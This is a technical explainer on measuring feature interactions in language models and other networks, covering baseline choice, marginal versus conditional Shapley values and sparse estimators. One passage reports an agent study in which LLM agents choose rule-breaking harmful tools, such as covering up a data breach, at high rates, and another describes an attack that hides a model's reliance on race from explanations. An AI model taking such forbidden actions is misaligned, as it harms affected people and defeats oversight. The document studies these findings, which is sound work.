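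A mask token may avoid this problem if the model learned during training to read it as missing information. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses one as the baseline for integrated gradients in a model that practised replacing tokens with masks throughout its training. The paper points out that autoregressive models, which predict each token from the ones before it, never learned to read zeros or padding as missing information. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) also masks words, for example "green" in "He is a green hand", and states that this removes a word's meaning without producing inputs unlike the training data. That is plausible for a model trained with the mask, but the mask is unfamiliar to an ordinary chatbot, so its effect there has to be tested.

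The choice between two artificial fillers sometimes matters little. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) tested attribution methods by overwriting tokens with zeros, then repeated the benchmark with padding tokens. The paper's own methods were best or tied for best in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, and on the LLaMA and Qwen models they kept their ranking against competing methods. The paper avoids tokens that mark the start or end of a text, because models can give these a lot of attention whatever the text contains. But Qwen's padding token is also its end-of-text token, so the precaution doesn't cover the Qwen models. Stable rankings of methods don't guarantee stable interaction scores, which depend on small differences between outputs.

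### How a filler can create an interaction

*OmniTrace* (2026) traces which parts of a video, recording or document a model's response depends on, and tests the result by hiding parts of the source. It also measured how much the filler itself lowers the probability of the response. Replacing every token of a random text passage with the same average embedding lowered the response's log-probability by 1.70 nats per token, whichever passage was hidden, making each token about 5.5 times less likely. Replacing the passage with the same number of blank tokens lowered it by 0.03 nats per token, making each token about 3% less likely. For video and audio, the average embedding gave similar results to black frames and near-silence. A filler that works for one kind of input can therefore be unusable for another.

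Such damage does not always distort an interaction. Suppose two passages are irrelevant to the answer, and hiding either one lowers the answer's log-probability by 1.70 nats. If hiding both lowers it by 3.40, the damage adds up and cancels out of the contrast, although each passage alone will look important. But if the first filler already does all the damage, hiding both lowers it by only 1.70. Relative to the full input, the log-probability is then 0 with both passages present and −1.70 in the other three cells. The contrast is 0 + 1.70 + 1.70 − 1.70 = +1.70, so two passages that the model ignores would appear to have a large synergy.

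*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) defines missingness bias as systematic errors caused by blanking out inputs, such as a classifier predicting "healthy" when part of its input is missing. It measures the bias by how far the model's overall mix of predictions shifts when features are missing at random. A simpler way to check the filler used in an interaction measurement is to apply it to parts of the prompt that should not matter. If the output changes much, the filler is unsuitable.

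Direct evidence of how far interaction scores move when the filler changes is harder to find. Heidari and Rabusseau (2026), in *TN-SHAP-G*, compare three fillers for networks that classify molecules, with each atom as a player. Absent atoms get the average features, all zeros or all ones. They recomputed the true scores for each filler and tested how well a fast approximation recovered them, but their table does not compare the true scores across fillers. For pairs, the cosine similarity between the approximate and true scores (1 means the same pattern) was 0.87 with averages, 0.88 with zeros and 0.72 with ones. The table also reports the standard deviation of the network's output across coalitions, which was 0.20 for averages, 0.24 for zeros and 6.45 for ones. Because the output varied about 30 times as much with ones, at least some of the underlying effects must be far larger with that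 filler.

### The other meaning of "baseline"

So far, "baseline" has meant the "off" level of the cues under study. Experimenters also use the word for the fixed setting of every other factor, which the first section called the context. These are separate choices. Even when the off level of both cues is clearly defined, changing the system prompt can change the contrast.

In *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put language-model agents in simulated dilemmas, such as whether to report a data breach when disclosure would endanger a large contract. The agent had six tools, three of which broke the rules, and the researchers counted how often a run ended with the harmful final action. They also ran a factor study on Qwen3-235B, changing one factor at a time from two starting conditions. Both conditions had high stakes, an explicit goal, and no statement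 about ethics or liability, but they differed in the feedback the agent got when it chose a harmful tool. With medium feedback, the environment gave strong warnings but carried out the action, while with high feedback it blocked the action.

| Change from the starting condition | Medium-feedback start (70.3%) | High-feedback start (79.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | 88.2% (+17.9) | 68.4% (−11.3) |
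| Utilitarian instruction | 98.7% (+28.4) | 56.8% (−22.9) |
| Virtue-ethics instruction | 92.9% (+22.6) | 69.9% (−9.8) |
| Rule-based (deontological) instruction | 65.6% (−4.7) | 71.9% (−7.8) |
| Implicit goal | 44.2% (−26.1) | 61.7% (−18.0) |
| Agent held liable | 57.6% (−12.7) | 62.8% (−16.9) |
| User held liable | 76.9% (+6.6) | 88.2% (+8.5) |
| High feedback | 64.1% (−6.2) | (start) |
| Medium feedback | (start) | 90.8% (+11.1) |
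| Low feedback | 98.7% (+28.4) | 93.5% (+13.8) |

Low stakes, the utilitarian instruction and the virtue-ethics instruction changed sign, raising the rate of harmful endings from the medium-feedback start and lowering it from the high-feedback start. Medium stakes also lowered the rate from the high-feedback start, to 75.8%. The rule-based instruction, the implicit goal and the two liability statements kept their signs, and their effects changed by about 2 to 8 points. If a paper had reported only one start, its advice to developers about whether to use utilitarian instructions would have depended on which start it was.

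If feedback were the only difference between the columns, the contrast between feedback and the utilitarian instruction would be 28.4 − (−22.9) = 51.3 points, and no change of scale could remove the reversal. Wang and colleagues suggest that an agent that weighs pros and cons complies when its harmful actions fail and finds reasons to break the rules when those actions succeed, but they did not test this explanation.

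The runs differed in more than feedback, since each includes the other's starting condition and the rates don't match. With medium feedback and everything else at its starting level, the rate was 70.3% in one run and 90.8% in the other. With high feedback, it was 64.1% and 79.7%. In the paper's main comparison of ten models, the same model under the same nominal settings scored 86.4%. One possible source of the mismatch is the scenarios. The researchers inserted the factor levels when a language model wrote the scenarios, so the plots may have varied along with the factors.

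An unexplained shift would cancel out if it moved every rate in a run equally, because each effect compares two rates from the same run. But rates can't exceed 100%, so those near it have less room to rise. If the medium-feedback rate was really 90.8%, the utilitarian instruction could have raised it by at most 9.2 points, not 28.4. The 51.3-point figure could therefore be much too high. Checking the reversals would also require repeating the experiment with the same scenarios in all four combinations of instruction and feedback.

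The feedback rows also mix the two meanings of "baseline". Feedback's starting condition is its off level, so moving that starting condition from medium to high changes which feedback differences the table lists, even if no rate changes. The same move changes the context for every other factor.

### One baseline or an average of many

The best argument for a single baseline is that it gives the interaction score a definite meaning. If the baseline is a product's default system prompt, the score describes how two edits to that prompt combine. Each coalition needs only one input, which a reader can inspect. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren, Hahn and Alcantara, 2026), a paper on the most popular software for Shapley-value explanations, cites Google's advice to use a single baseline only when there is an "informative reference" for comparison.

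Many inputs have no such reference. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) describes a linear model that uses height, weight and gender, with a baseline of all zeros. For the same man and the same predictions, gender gets a score of 0 if the data code men as 0, and −10 if they code men as 1. Interactions also depend on the coding. Recoding one cue in x₁x₂ so that 0 means present moves the zero baseline from the first row of the four-baseline table to the third, and the interaction drops from 1 to 0.

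Using the average as the baseline solves the coding problem for linear models, but it compares the man with someone half male and half female, who appears nowhere in the data. An average image used as the baseline gives too little credit to regions that resemble it. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point, and that choosing between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally change the scores.

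Chen and colleagues therefore recommend averaging over many baselines. With the marginal value function, which draws the absent features from the data, the Shapley value is the average of the Shapley values for the individual baselines. The same is true of interaction scores, because they are also sums and differences of outputs. However, the average can hide disagreement between baselines. For x₁x₂, giving equal weight to the baselines (0, 0) and (2, 0) averages interactions of 1 and −1 to 0, so the spread is worth reporting as well.

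An analyst who averages over baselines still has to choose which ones to include. Chen and colleagues give the example of explaining an older man's risk of death. If the baselines are other older men, the explanation covers what is unusual about him within that group, and his age and sex will matter less than if the baselines were the whole population.

Herren and colleagues show how large the difference can be. They calculate the Shapley values of the three features at the input (1, 1, 1), first for the function −2x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 0.5x₃ and then for the same function minus 2x₂x₃. The table gives the results.

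| Baseline | Without the product | With the product |
|---|---|---|
| Independent values centred on 0 | −2.00, 1.50, 0.50 | −2.00, 0.50, −0.50 |
| Single baseline | −2.00, 1.50, 0.50 | −2.00, 0.50, −0.50 |
| Correlated values centred on 0 | −0.39, −0.03, 0.41 | −0.47, −0.01, −0.02 |
| Independent values close to the input | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

They call these baselines "far from interchangeable". In the first two rows, the product lowers the scores of x₂ and x₃ by 1 each, which is half of a pair term of −2. The two rows agree because the function is multilinear and the single baseline is at the average. In the last row, the baselines are centred on the input itself. The formula for the pair term then gives −2 × (1 − 1) × (1 − 1) = 0, and the interaction leaves no trace, although the function still contains it. (The third row, where filling in absent features uses their correlations, belongs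 to the next section.)

### Two named levels instead of absence

An experimenter can measure how two specific changes to a prompt interact by giving each cue two realistic levels and running the four combinations, with neither cue ever absent. The African-language experiment did this with the user's suggestion and the user's assertion. In the agent study, the goal was either an explicit order to put one party's interests above the rules or a softer instruction to create value for that party. Neither comparison requires a mask token, an average embedding or a claim that one of the levels is neutral.

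The approach also suits cues that people normally think of as present or absent. A prompt without an instruction to verify is an ordinary prompt, so "no instruction" can be a named level like any other. Absence is a problem mostly when a method removes words or passages from a finished text, because the remainder may not be something a user would write.

The contrast then applies only to the chosen levels. As in the formula (1 − b₁)(1 − b₂), its size depends on how far apart the levels are, so a mild and a strong version of one cue can give different interactions with the same second cue. Three levels of feedback and two kinds of instruction give three pairwise contrasts, two of which are independent, and the contrasts can differ in sign. The approach also doesn't extend easily to explaining every word of a long prompt, because each word would need its own realistic alternative.

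The experimenter must still choose the context. The simplest remedy is to repeat the four combinations in several settings that matter in practice, using the same scenarios each time, and report the contrast for each setting alongside the average. The agent study could run the utilitarian instruction with and without refusals on the same dilemmas. This would add only two conditions to a one-factor design and show whether the reversal is real.

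## What goes wrong when inputs are correlated?

Users who mention a medical degree also tend to use medical vocabulary, so in real prompts the two cues mostly appear together or not at all. To measure how they interact, an analyst needs the model's output with one cue present and the other absent, but correlated data contain few such inputs. An analyst who fills in the absent cue with values from the data can either ignore the correlation or respect it. The two choices give different scores, and either score can be badly misleading.

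### Two ways to fill in an absent feature

The marginal value function keeps the features in a coalition T at their actual values and draws all the others from the data without regard to T. The conditional value function draws the others only from inputs that have the same values for T:

marginal: F(T) = E[f(x_T, X_rest)]

conditional: F(T) = E[f(X) | X_T = x_T]

Suppose a medical model uses age and blood pressure, and an analyst wants to explain its output for an 80-year-old. The marginal function combines the age of 80 with blood pressures from the whole population, including children. The conditional function uses only the blood pressures of other 80-year-olds.

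The difference is easy to calculate for two standard normal inputs (mean 0, variance 1) with correlation r, because the expected value of x₂ when x₁ = 1 is r, and the average of x₁x₂ over the data is also r. The table lists the four values used to explain the output at (1, 1) for a model that adds its inputs and for one that multiplies them. The last column is the interaction contrast of those values.

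| Model | Absent features | Neither kept | x₁ kept | x₂ kept | Both kept | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | Set to zero | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| x₁ + x₂ | Marginal | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| x₁ + x₂ | Conditional | 0 | 1 + r | 1 + r | 2 | −2r |
| x₁ · x₂ | Set to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ · x₂ | Marginal | r | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 + r |
| x₁ · x₂ | Conditional | r | r | r | 1 | 1 − r |

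With r = 0.5, the conditional value function gives the additive model an interaction of −1. Keeping x₁ contributes 1 directly and another r because x₂ is then likely to be high as well, and keeping x₂ contributes the same. The two single effects therefore add up to 2 + 2r, but keeping both inputs contributes 2, so the interaction is −2r. With r = −0.5, it is +1. This apparent redundancy or synergy comes entirely from the correlation in the data. The correlation also explains the row of correlated baselines in the previous section, where the score of x₁ in a purely additive model shrank from −2 to −0.39.

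The marginal function has a smaller problem. It removes the dependence between kept and absent features but preserves the dependence among the absent ones. The product averages r when neither input is kept and 0 when one is kept, so the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + r. To remove the extra r, the analyst has to draw every feature independently, which Herren and colleagues say the functional ANOVA reading requires.

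Fumagalli and colleagues give general formulas for normal inputs with any means, variances and coefficients. These reduce to the six values above when the means are 0, the variances are 1 and the covariance is r. To get the conditional pair term for a linear model, they subtract one amount for each input: the input's deviation from its mean, times the other input's coefficient, times the covariance, divided by the input's own variance. Here each amount is r, so the term is −r − r = −2r. For the product, the conditional term is the marginal term, 1 + r, minus 2r, which gives 1 − r.

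The spurious −2r is the value of the pair term at one point. The additive model's conditional pair term is −r(x₁ + x₂), a sum of single-input functions, so its interaction contrast between any two levels of x₁ and any two levels of x₂ is zero. With only two inputs, an analyst can therefore avoid the error by computing this contrast from four values of the pair term.

With a third input, the conditional value function can give a nonzero interaction between two cues that the model ignores. Suppose a model responds only to cue 3, and in the data cue 3 appears exactly when cues 1 and 2 both do. The conditional value with cues 1 and 2 kept is then 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise, so their contrast is +1. With the marginal value function, the contrast is 0.

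Conditional pair terms can also be negatively correlated with the output they help explain. *InstaSHAP* shows this with the function f = x + xy. As the two inputs become more correlated, the correlation between the interaction term and f falls from positive to negative. Once it is negative, adding the term on its own makes the prediction worse. With standard normal inputs, the covariance between the term and the output is 1 − 4r², which is negative once r exceeds 0.5. The paper advises interpreting the interaction only together with the other terms.

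### Networks that agree on all the data

The marginal value function fails in the opposite way. Suppose two on/off cues always occur together in the training data and are on in half of the inputs. All four networks below output 0 when both cues are off and 1 when both are on. They differ only on inputs with only one cue on, which never appear in the training data.

| Network | Output with cue 1 only | Output with cue 2 only | Contrast | Marginal interaction | Conditional interaction |
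|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ · x₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| max(x₁, x₂) | 1 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

No test on such data could distinguish these networks, yet their contrasts range from 1 to −1. If the outputs for the single cues are a and b, the contrast is 1 − a − b. The data determine the 1, but a and b are whatever the network's design and training happened to produce for inputs that were not in the training data.

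The contrast is still informative about the network. If an attacker sends only one of the cues, the first network doesn't respond and the third responds fully, so a developer would want to know which one is in use. But the contrast doesn't describe how the network behaves on its data, and retraining could change it without changing any test-set score.

The conditional value function, by contrast, gives all four networks a score of −0.5, including the last, which ignores cue 2. The score measures redundancy in the data, because neither cue adds information once the other is known.

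*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) shows that the problem is general. If n features derive from d hidden factors with little noise, the features satisfy n − d constraints. Each constraint gives an expression that equals zero on real data, so adding it to a model's inputs doesn't change the model's behaviour on that data. Many functions therefore fit the data identically but have different marginal scores.

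### Should the explanation break the correlation?

Researchers often call the marginal approach "interventional" or "off-manifold" and the conditional approach "observational" or "on-manifold". The data manifold is the region of possible inputs where real data lie. Much of the dispute concerns the popular SHAP software. Its original theory used the conditional value function, which is hard to compute, so the software approximated it with the marginal one.

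Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the approximation, not the theory, was right. They say an input's contribution should be measured by setting its value and seeing what happens. If two inputs share a cause, observing that the first is high also gives evidence about the second, so part of the change in the expected output is due to the second, whereas setting the first input directly does not change the second.

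Features change together in the real world, but Janzing and colleagues distinguish a real feature from the number entered into the program. The numbers cause the output, and this is the only causal knowledge the calculation needs.

Their main example is the last network in the table, f = x₁. Under the conditional value function, the Shapley value of the ignored cue is 1/4 when both cues are on, the same as that of the cue the network uses. Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, point out a further consequence, that the scores depend on which unused features the analyst lists. Let f = x₁ + x₃, where x₂ is always equal to x₃, x₁ is independent of both, and each cue is on half the time. With all three cues on, x₁ and x₃ score 1/2 each if the analyst leaves out x₂. If the analyst includes it, x₁ keeps its 1/2 and x₃ has to share, so x₂ and x₃ get 1/4 each. (The paper has x₂ and x₃ scoring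 higher than x₁, which is the wrong way round.)

Frye and colleagues argue for conditional scores. Marginal scores require the model's output on inputs that combine some of one person's features with some of another's. Networks can behave erratically on inputs unlike their training data, so the scores may reflect meaningless outputs. They call this a "garbage-in-garbage-out problem".

They tested this on artificial data with a known right answer. Each of 10,000 data points had 20 features, all noisy copies of one hidden value, 0 or 1. In the 1% of points that were outliers, the first five features copied the opposite value. An outlier detector identified every outlier, so a correct explanation should give those five features the highest scores. The marginal scores failed in a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and in two-thirds at the highest, while the conditional scores failed far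 less often. The marginal method splices together points with different hidden values, which creates new outliers, and the detector reacted to these. The experiment was fair to the marginal method but favorable to the conditional one, because it used the true conditional distributions, which are almost never known outside a simulation.

In their second example, Frye and colleagues took a network that predicts income from census data and fine-tuned it to depend less on the input for sex. The new network made the same predictions on 98.5% of the data. Its marginal score for sex fell to zero, but its conditional scores were almost the same as the original network's. Both sides can be right here. A score of zero may accurately describe how the network uses that one input and still mislead a regulator who asks whether women get different predictions, because other columns carry the same information.

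Deliberate deception is a harder problem for interventional scores. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) describes a 2020 attack on models that decided entirely by a sensitive feature, such as race, on realistic inputs. The attackers changed the models' behavior only on unrealistic inputs, and that feature then received no credit in the marginal scores. Janzing and colleagues' argument does not protect against this attack, because setting inputs independently is what produces the unrealistic inputs.

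Conditional scores are vulnerable too, mainly because analysts have to estimate them. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) show in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* that someone can manipulate either kind of score by changing the model where data are rare. They also point out that averaging over the matching rows of a dataset fails when every row has unique values. The input then matches only itself, so every coalition except the empty one has the full output as its value. Every feature gets the same score, and for two features the interaction equals minus the whole change in output, whatever the model does. This would happen with nearly all long prompts, because they are rarely repeated exactly.

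Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the purpose, and they give an example for each side. In the first, a bank's model predicts whether applicants will default on a loan, and applicants want to know what to change. The researchers ranked each applicant's features by their scores, then replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster when they used the interventional ranking.

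In the second example, the goal was to find the genes that determine a drug response. They simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick a few features from each correlated group. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes because it also credited genes correlated with the ones the lasso had picked. Changing a model's inputs is an intervention and finding genes is a question about the data, so each test was bound to favour the winner to some extent, which rather supports their thesis.

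They add that an analyst can sometimes change the model instead of the explanation method. An elastic net spreads weight over correlated genes, so the interventional scores spread credit over them too.

The disagreement continues. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey described the value function as often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution. They match the interventional version to debugging and the study of mechanisms, and the conditional version to predictive importance. The interventional version is the right one for measuring how two manipulations of a prompt combine in a model's decision, because the experimenter sets the cues, though some of the resulting prompts may be unlike anything in the training data.

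### Attempts at a middle way

ManifoldShap, proposed by Taufiq and colleagues, intervenes on the kept features, draws the others independently of them, and averages the output only over combinations that fall inside a chosen region, such as the data manifold. It resists the attack above and is much less sensitive to correlations than the ordinary conditional function. But the analyst has to choose the region and often has to train a classifier to recognise it.

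ManifoldShap also can't help when the correlation is perfect. If two cues always occur together, the only realistic combination with cue 1 on also has cue 2 on, so ManifoldShap gives −0.5 to all four networks, as the conditional function does.

Yeh and colleagues instead multiply the model's output on each input by that input's probability, so that impossible inputs count as zero. With both cues off as the baseline, their method gives +0.5 for each of the same four networks. The two methods, both designed to account for the data distribution, therefore give opposite signs on the same data, and neither distinguishes the networks. Taufiq and colleagues object that Yeh and colleagues' scores explain the product of model and probability, not the model itself. For two independent standard normal inputs and f = exp(x₁²/2), the product depends only on x₂, so x₁ gets no credit even though f depends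 only on x₁.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) still uses interventions but lets their effects spread through the causal links between the real features. If a medical degree leads people to use medical vocabulary, setting the degree changes the expected vocabulary, but not the other way around. The analyst needs to know those causal links, which are unknown for most datasets.

A simpler option is to report the marginal (interventional) and conditional scores side by side. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) unifies the two versions by separating the model's contribution from that of dependence among the features. In the table for normal inputs, the conditional interaction minus the marginal one is −2r for both the sum and the product, so reporting both scores would show how much of each comes from the correlation.

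### Decompositions built for dependent inputs

Functional ANOVA's simple averaging formula separates the terms cleanly only if the inputs are independent. In a 2007 article, Hooker objected that the usual diagnostics put too much weight on regions where data almost never occur, and proposed a generalized functional ANOVA. His version requires each term to be uncorrelated with every function of any smaller set of its own inputs, with all averages weighted by how often each combination of inputs occurs. The conditional pair term −r(x₁ + x₂) breaks this rule. Under Hooker's rule, the additive model's pair term is zero whatever the correlation.

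For the product of two standard normal inputs, the rule gives

main effect of each input: r/(1 + r²) · (x² − 1)

pair term: x₁x₂ − r − both main effects

At (1, 1) the main effects vanish and the pair term is 1 − r. As with independent inputs, the pair term has the same interaction contrast as the model. But the interaction's share of the output's variance is ((1 − r²)/(1 + r²))², which is 100% with no correlation, 36% at r = 0.5 and about 1% at r = 0.9. When the two inputs are nearly equal, x₁x₂ is nearly x₁², so a function of one input can account for most of the output's variance.

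Herren and colleagues note that the simple formula no longer applies in the generalization. The main effects can also remain correlated with each other, so their variances can't simply be summed. Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023), in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*, prove that a unique decomposition exists under two conditions. No group of inputs can be a function of another group, and the dependence can't be degenerate, roughly meaning that no two groups are perfectly correlated once the inputs they share are set aside. Two cues that always occur together violate the first condition, since each is a function of the other. Il Idrissi and colleagues also define separate indices for the effects of interaction and of dependence.

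For on/off cues, there is now an exact formula. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, build each term by dividing a plus or minus sign by the probability of the combination. For a model with two cues, the pair term is

pair term = ± c / P(x₁, x₂)

with a plus if the cues are both on or both off and a minus otherwise. The constant c is the interaction contrast divided by the sum of 1/P over the four combinations. The table applies this to f = x₁x₂, where each cue is on half the time and the contrast is always 1.

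| How often the cues agree | Pair term with both on | Interaction's share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (independent) | 0.25 | 33% |
| 75% | 0.125 | 20% |
| 90% | 0.05 | 9% |
| 99% | 0.005 | 1% |
| 100% | not unique | not unique |

In the last row, two of the four combinations have probability zero, so several decompositions fit equally well. For example, x₁x₂ can be written as a constant plus an effect of cue 1, an effect of cue 2, or a pure interaction. Ferrere and colleagues prefer the simplest version, with effects of the lowest order, which would give no interaction for any of the four networks above. This convention is sensible for summarising data, but its result doesn't show whether the cues interact in the network. The exact calculation also has one unknown for every combination of values, and Ferrere and colleagues put the practical limit at about 10,000 combinations, or 13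 on/off cues.

*Generalized Functional ANOVA* (May 2026) extends the approach to continuous inputs. It multiplies simple polynomials of the inputs together and divides the result by the inputs' probability density, which produces building blocks that obey Hooker's rule. Regressing the model's outputs on these building blocks then gives the decomposition. The proof assumes that the inputs lie in a box and that their density never falls below some positive minimum, which rules out empty regions. Even the normal inputs in the first table would need truncating. How many building blocks to use and how accurate the estimates are remain open questions.

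Accumulated local effects avoid unrealistic inputs without estimating a full decomposition. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) gives an example with two nearly equal inputs, x₂ ≈ x₁. The usual plot shows the effect of x₁ at 0.3 by averaging the model's output over every value of x₂, but most of those values, combined with x₁ = 0.3, are far from any data. Averaging only over inputs with x₁ near 0.3 avoids this, but mixes the effect of x₂ into that of x₁. For the additive model with standard normal inputs, this second method would give a slope of 1 + r instead of 1.

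Apley's solution averages small changes in the output instead of the output itself. At each value of x₁, it nudges x₁ for the nearby data points and averages the resulting changes, then adds up these averages along the range of x₁. For the sum, the effect of x₂ cancels because x₂ stays fixed during each nudge, so the slope is 1. For a pair, the method accumulates small interaction contrasts in the same way and then subtracts the single effects. The sum gets a pair effect of 0, and the product gets x₁x₂ − r(x₁² + x₂²)/2, which is again 1 − r at (1, 1).

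This works well for continuous inputs whose data points have close neighbours, but it doesn't solve the problem for prompt cues. A cue that is either on or off has only one step, and the contrast for that step needs all four combinations of the two cues, including any that never occur.

König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, ask a different question, namely how well features predict an outcome together compared with separately. Measured by explained variance, the joint predictive power minus the two separate ones is their "cooperative impact". They prove that it splits into two parts:

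cooperative impact = interaction surplus − main-effect dependence

The interaction surplus is the variance that no sum of separate functions of the two groups can explain. The dependence part measures how much the separate effects overlap, and it can be negative. For example, if the outcome is x₁ + x₂ and the correlation is −0.5, each input alone explains a variance of 0.25 and both together explain 1. The cooperative impact is therefore +0.5, even though there is no interaction.

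The two parts can also cancel each other. In one of their examples, the outcome is x₁ + x₂ + √6·x₁x₂ and the correlation is 0.5. Each input alone explains exactly half the variance and both together explain all of it, as they would if the inputs were independent and their effects additive. The interaction surplus is 2.7 out of a total variance of 10.5, but the dependence cancels it exactly.

To estimate the split, the analyst compares a flexible model with one that sums a separate function of each group. In house-price data, longitude and latitude were useful mainly through an interaction, while proximity to the ocean was useful on its own but replaceable by the other features. The method handles only two groups at a time and only squared error. It describes the best possible predictor of the outcome, so it can't show how a particular network combines its inputs. If the two cues always occur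 together, the interaction surplus is zero for every outcome.

### Assigning the cues independently

An experimenter who writes the prompts can make the cues independent, even if they are correlated elsewhere, by running all four combinations equally often or deciding each cue by its own coin flip. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the marginal and conditional value functions agree when the features are independent, so the choice between them doesn't affect the score. The generalized decompositions also reduce to ordinary functional ANOVA in that case.

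The experimenter should also either hold the other cues in the prompt fixed or assign them separately. If a template adds a formal greeting whenever the two cues being studied are both on, the greeting acts like cue 3 in the earlier example, and its effect will look like an interaction between them.

The four measured outputs can also be reweighted later to match how often each combination occurs in real use. In the African-language experiment, the pair term has a standard deviation of 4.9 points when all four combinations are equally common. If users instead rarely combined assertion with the instruction to verify, so that each appeared in half of messages but 90% of messages contained exactly one of them, the formula of Ferrere and colleagues would give a standard deviation of 3.0 points from the same four rates. The reverse calculation is impossible when a combination never occurs in the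 observational data, because its output was never measured.

Random assignment doesn't make the combinations any more familiar to the network. Few messages in the training data both claim to come from a doctor and misunderstand basic medicine, so the model's response to such a message may depend on accidents of training. Experimenters can reduce the problem by choosing versions of the cues so that all four combinations are messages someone might plausibly send, and by reading the prompts to check. They can also report how often each combination occurs in logs, where logs exist. If one of the four is practically absent, the contrast still describes the network correctly, but a quarter of the evidence comes from inputs the network was never trained to handle.

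## How accurate are the estimates, and how can they be checked?

Computing an interaction index exactly requires the model's output for every coalition. With n players there are 2ⁿ coalitions, or about a million for 20 players and 10³⁰ for 100. Researchers therefore estimate the index from a sample of coalitions, which adds error. If the model's decisions involve randomness, each output is also noisy.

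### Sampling orderings or coalitions

The Shapley interaction index is an average over random orderings of the cues, so the simplest estimator averages over a sample of orderings. With 20 cues, the analyst adds the cues one at a time in a random order and records the output after each step. For each pair of neighbours in the order, the analyst also runs the network with the second cue added but not the first, which gives the last output needed for that pair's contrast. Each ordering takes about 40 outputs and gives contrasts for 19 of the 190 pairs. Getting 100 contrasts per pair therefore takes about 1,000 orderings, or 40,000 outputs.

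SHAP-IQ, the sampling method of Fumagalli and colleagues, uses model outputs more efficiently because a single output can update all 190 pair scores. They prove that a pair's score is a weighted sum of the outputs of all coalitions. The weight is positive if the coalition contains both players or neither, and negative if it contains only one. The index determines the weight's size. The method evaluates all of the smallest and largest coalitions, samples the rest, and divides each sampled output by its probability of being drawn. The estimates are correct on average, and the chance of missing by more than ε is at most σ²/(Kε²), where K is the number of samples and σ² is the variance of one weighted output. Halving the error takes four times as many samples.

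Faith-Shap scores are the coefficients of a best-fitting formula, so weighted regression is the natural way to estimate them. The analyst draws coalitions with the weights from the definition, runs the model on each, and fits one coefficient per cue and per pair. Every output again helps estimate every score, but the analyst has to estimate all the scores together. The regression needs at least as many outputs as coefficients, and there are 210 coefficients for 20 cues, 5,050 for 100 and about half a million for 1,000.

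Fumagalli and colleagues compared the estimators on a film-review classifier, using reviews of 14 words so that they could compute the exact scores. SHAP-IQ was clearly more accurate than sampling orderings, but regression was more accurate than SHAP-IQ for Faith-Shap. On an artificial function of 30 features, built from 50 all-or-nothing functions of random sizes, SHAP-IQ was also more accurate than regression. They conclude that no estimator is most accurate in every case.

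### Assuming that only a few interactions matter

An estimator has to assume something about the model to handle hundreds of features. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a small number of interactions, each among a few features, drive the output. It represents the output as a sum of Fourier terms, one per set of features. Each term is the set's coefficient, multiplied by 1 if an even number of the set's features are present and by −1 if the number is odd. If each feature is present half the time, these are the functional ANOVA terms.

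The method finds the large coefficients without listing the candidates:

1. It draws eight random groups of features and runs the 256 input patterns that come from combining them. Transforming the 256 outputs gives 256 sums, and every Fourier coefficient falls into exactly one of them. If few coefficients are large, most sums contain at most one.
2. To identify the set behind a large sum, it repeats the patterns with certain features flipped. The coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of the flipped features. An error-correcting code, of the kind used to send messages over noisy channels, chooses the flips so that about 5·log₂(n) of them identify any set of up to five features.
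3. It does all of this with three independent draws of the groups. Once it has decoded a coefficient in one draw, it subtracts it from the sums in the others, which may leave another coefficient there on its own.

For 1,000 features this takes about 3 × 256 × 50, or 38,000 model calls. There are 499,500 pairs alone.

Kang and colleagues warn that the method can fail if the output isn't sparse. For example, suppose an agent acts when at least 11 of 21 cues are present, and each cue is present half the time. The 21 single-cue terms explain 65% of the variance. The 1,330 three-way terms together explain another 11%, less than 0.01% each, and the rest is spread over larger sets. A search for a few large coefficients would find the single cues and miss nearly all of the interaction.

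Sparsity also depends on how one writes the function. An output that is 1 only when ten particular cues are all present has a single Möbius coefficient but 1,024 Fourier coefficients, all equally small. The paper still argues for the Fourier form because it handles noise better. A ten-way Möbius coefficient adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, so their errors accumulate, while a Fourier coefficient is an average over all outputs. An earlier algorithm based on Möbius coefficients failed in practice for this reason.

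### Fitting a cheaper model first

Making about 20,000 calls for 100 features still takes a lot of compute with a large language model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of calls by assuming a hierarchy, in which a large interaction among several features comes with large interactions among its subsets. To test this, they ran SPEX on 20 inputs from a review task and an image-captioning task until it predicted the output well. When they removed one feature from a large interaction, the remaining set was also among the large interactions more than 80% of the time.

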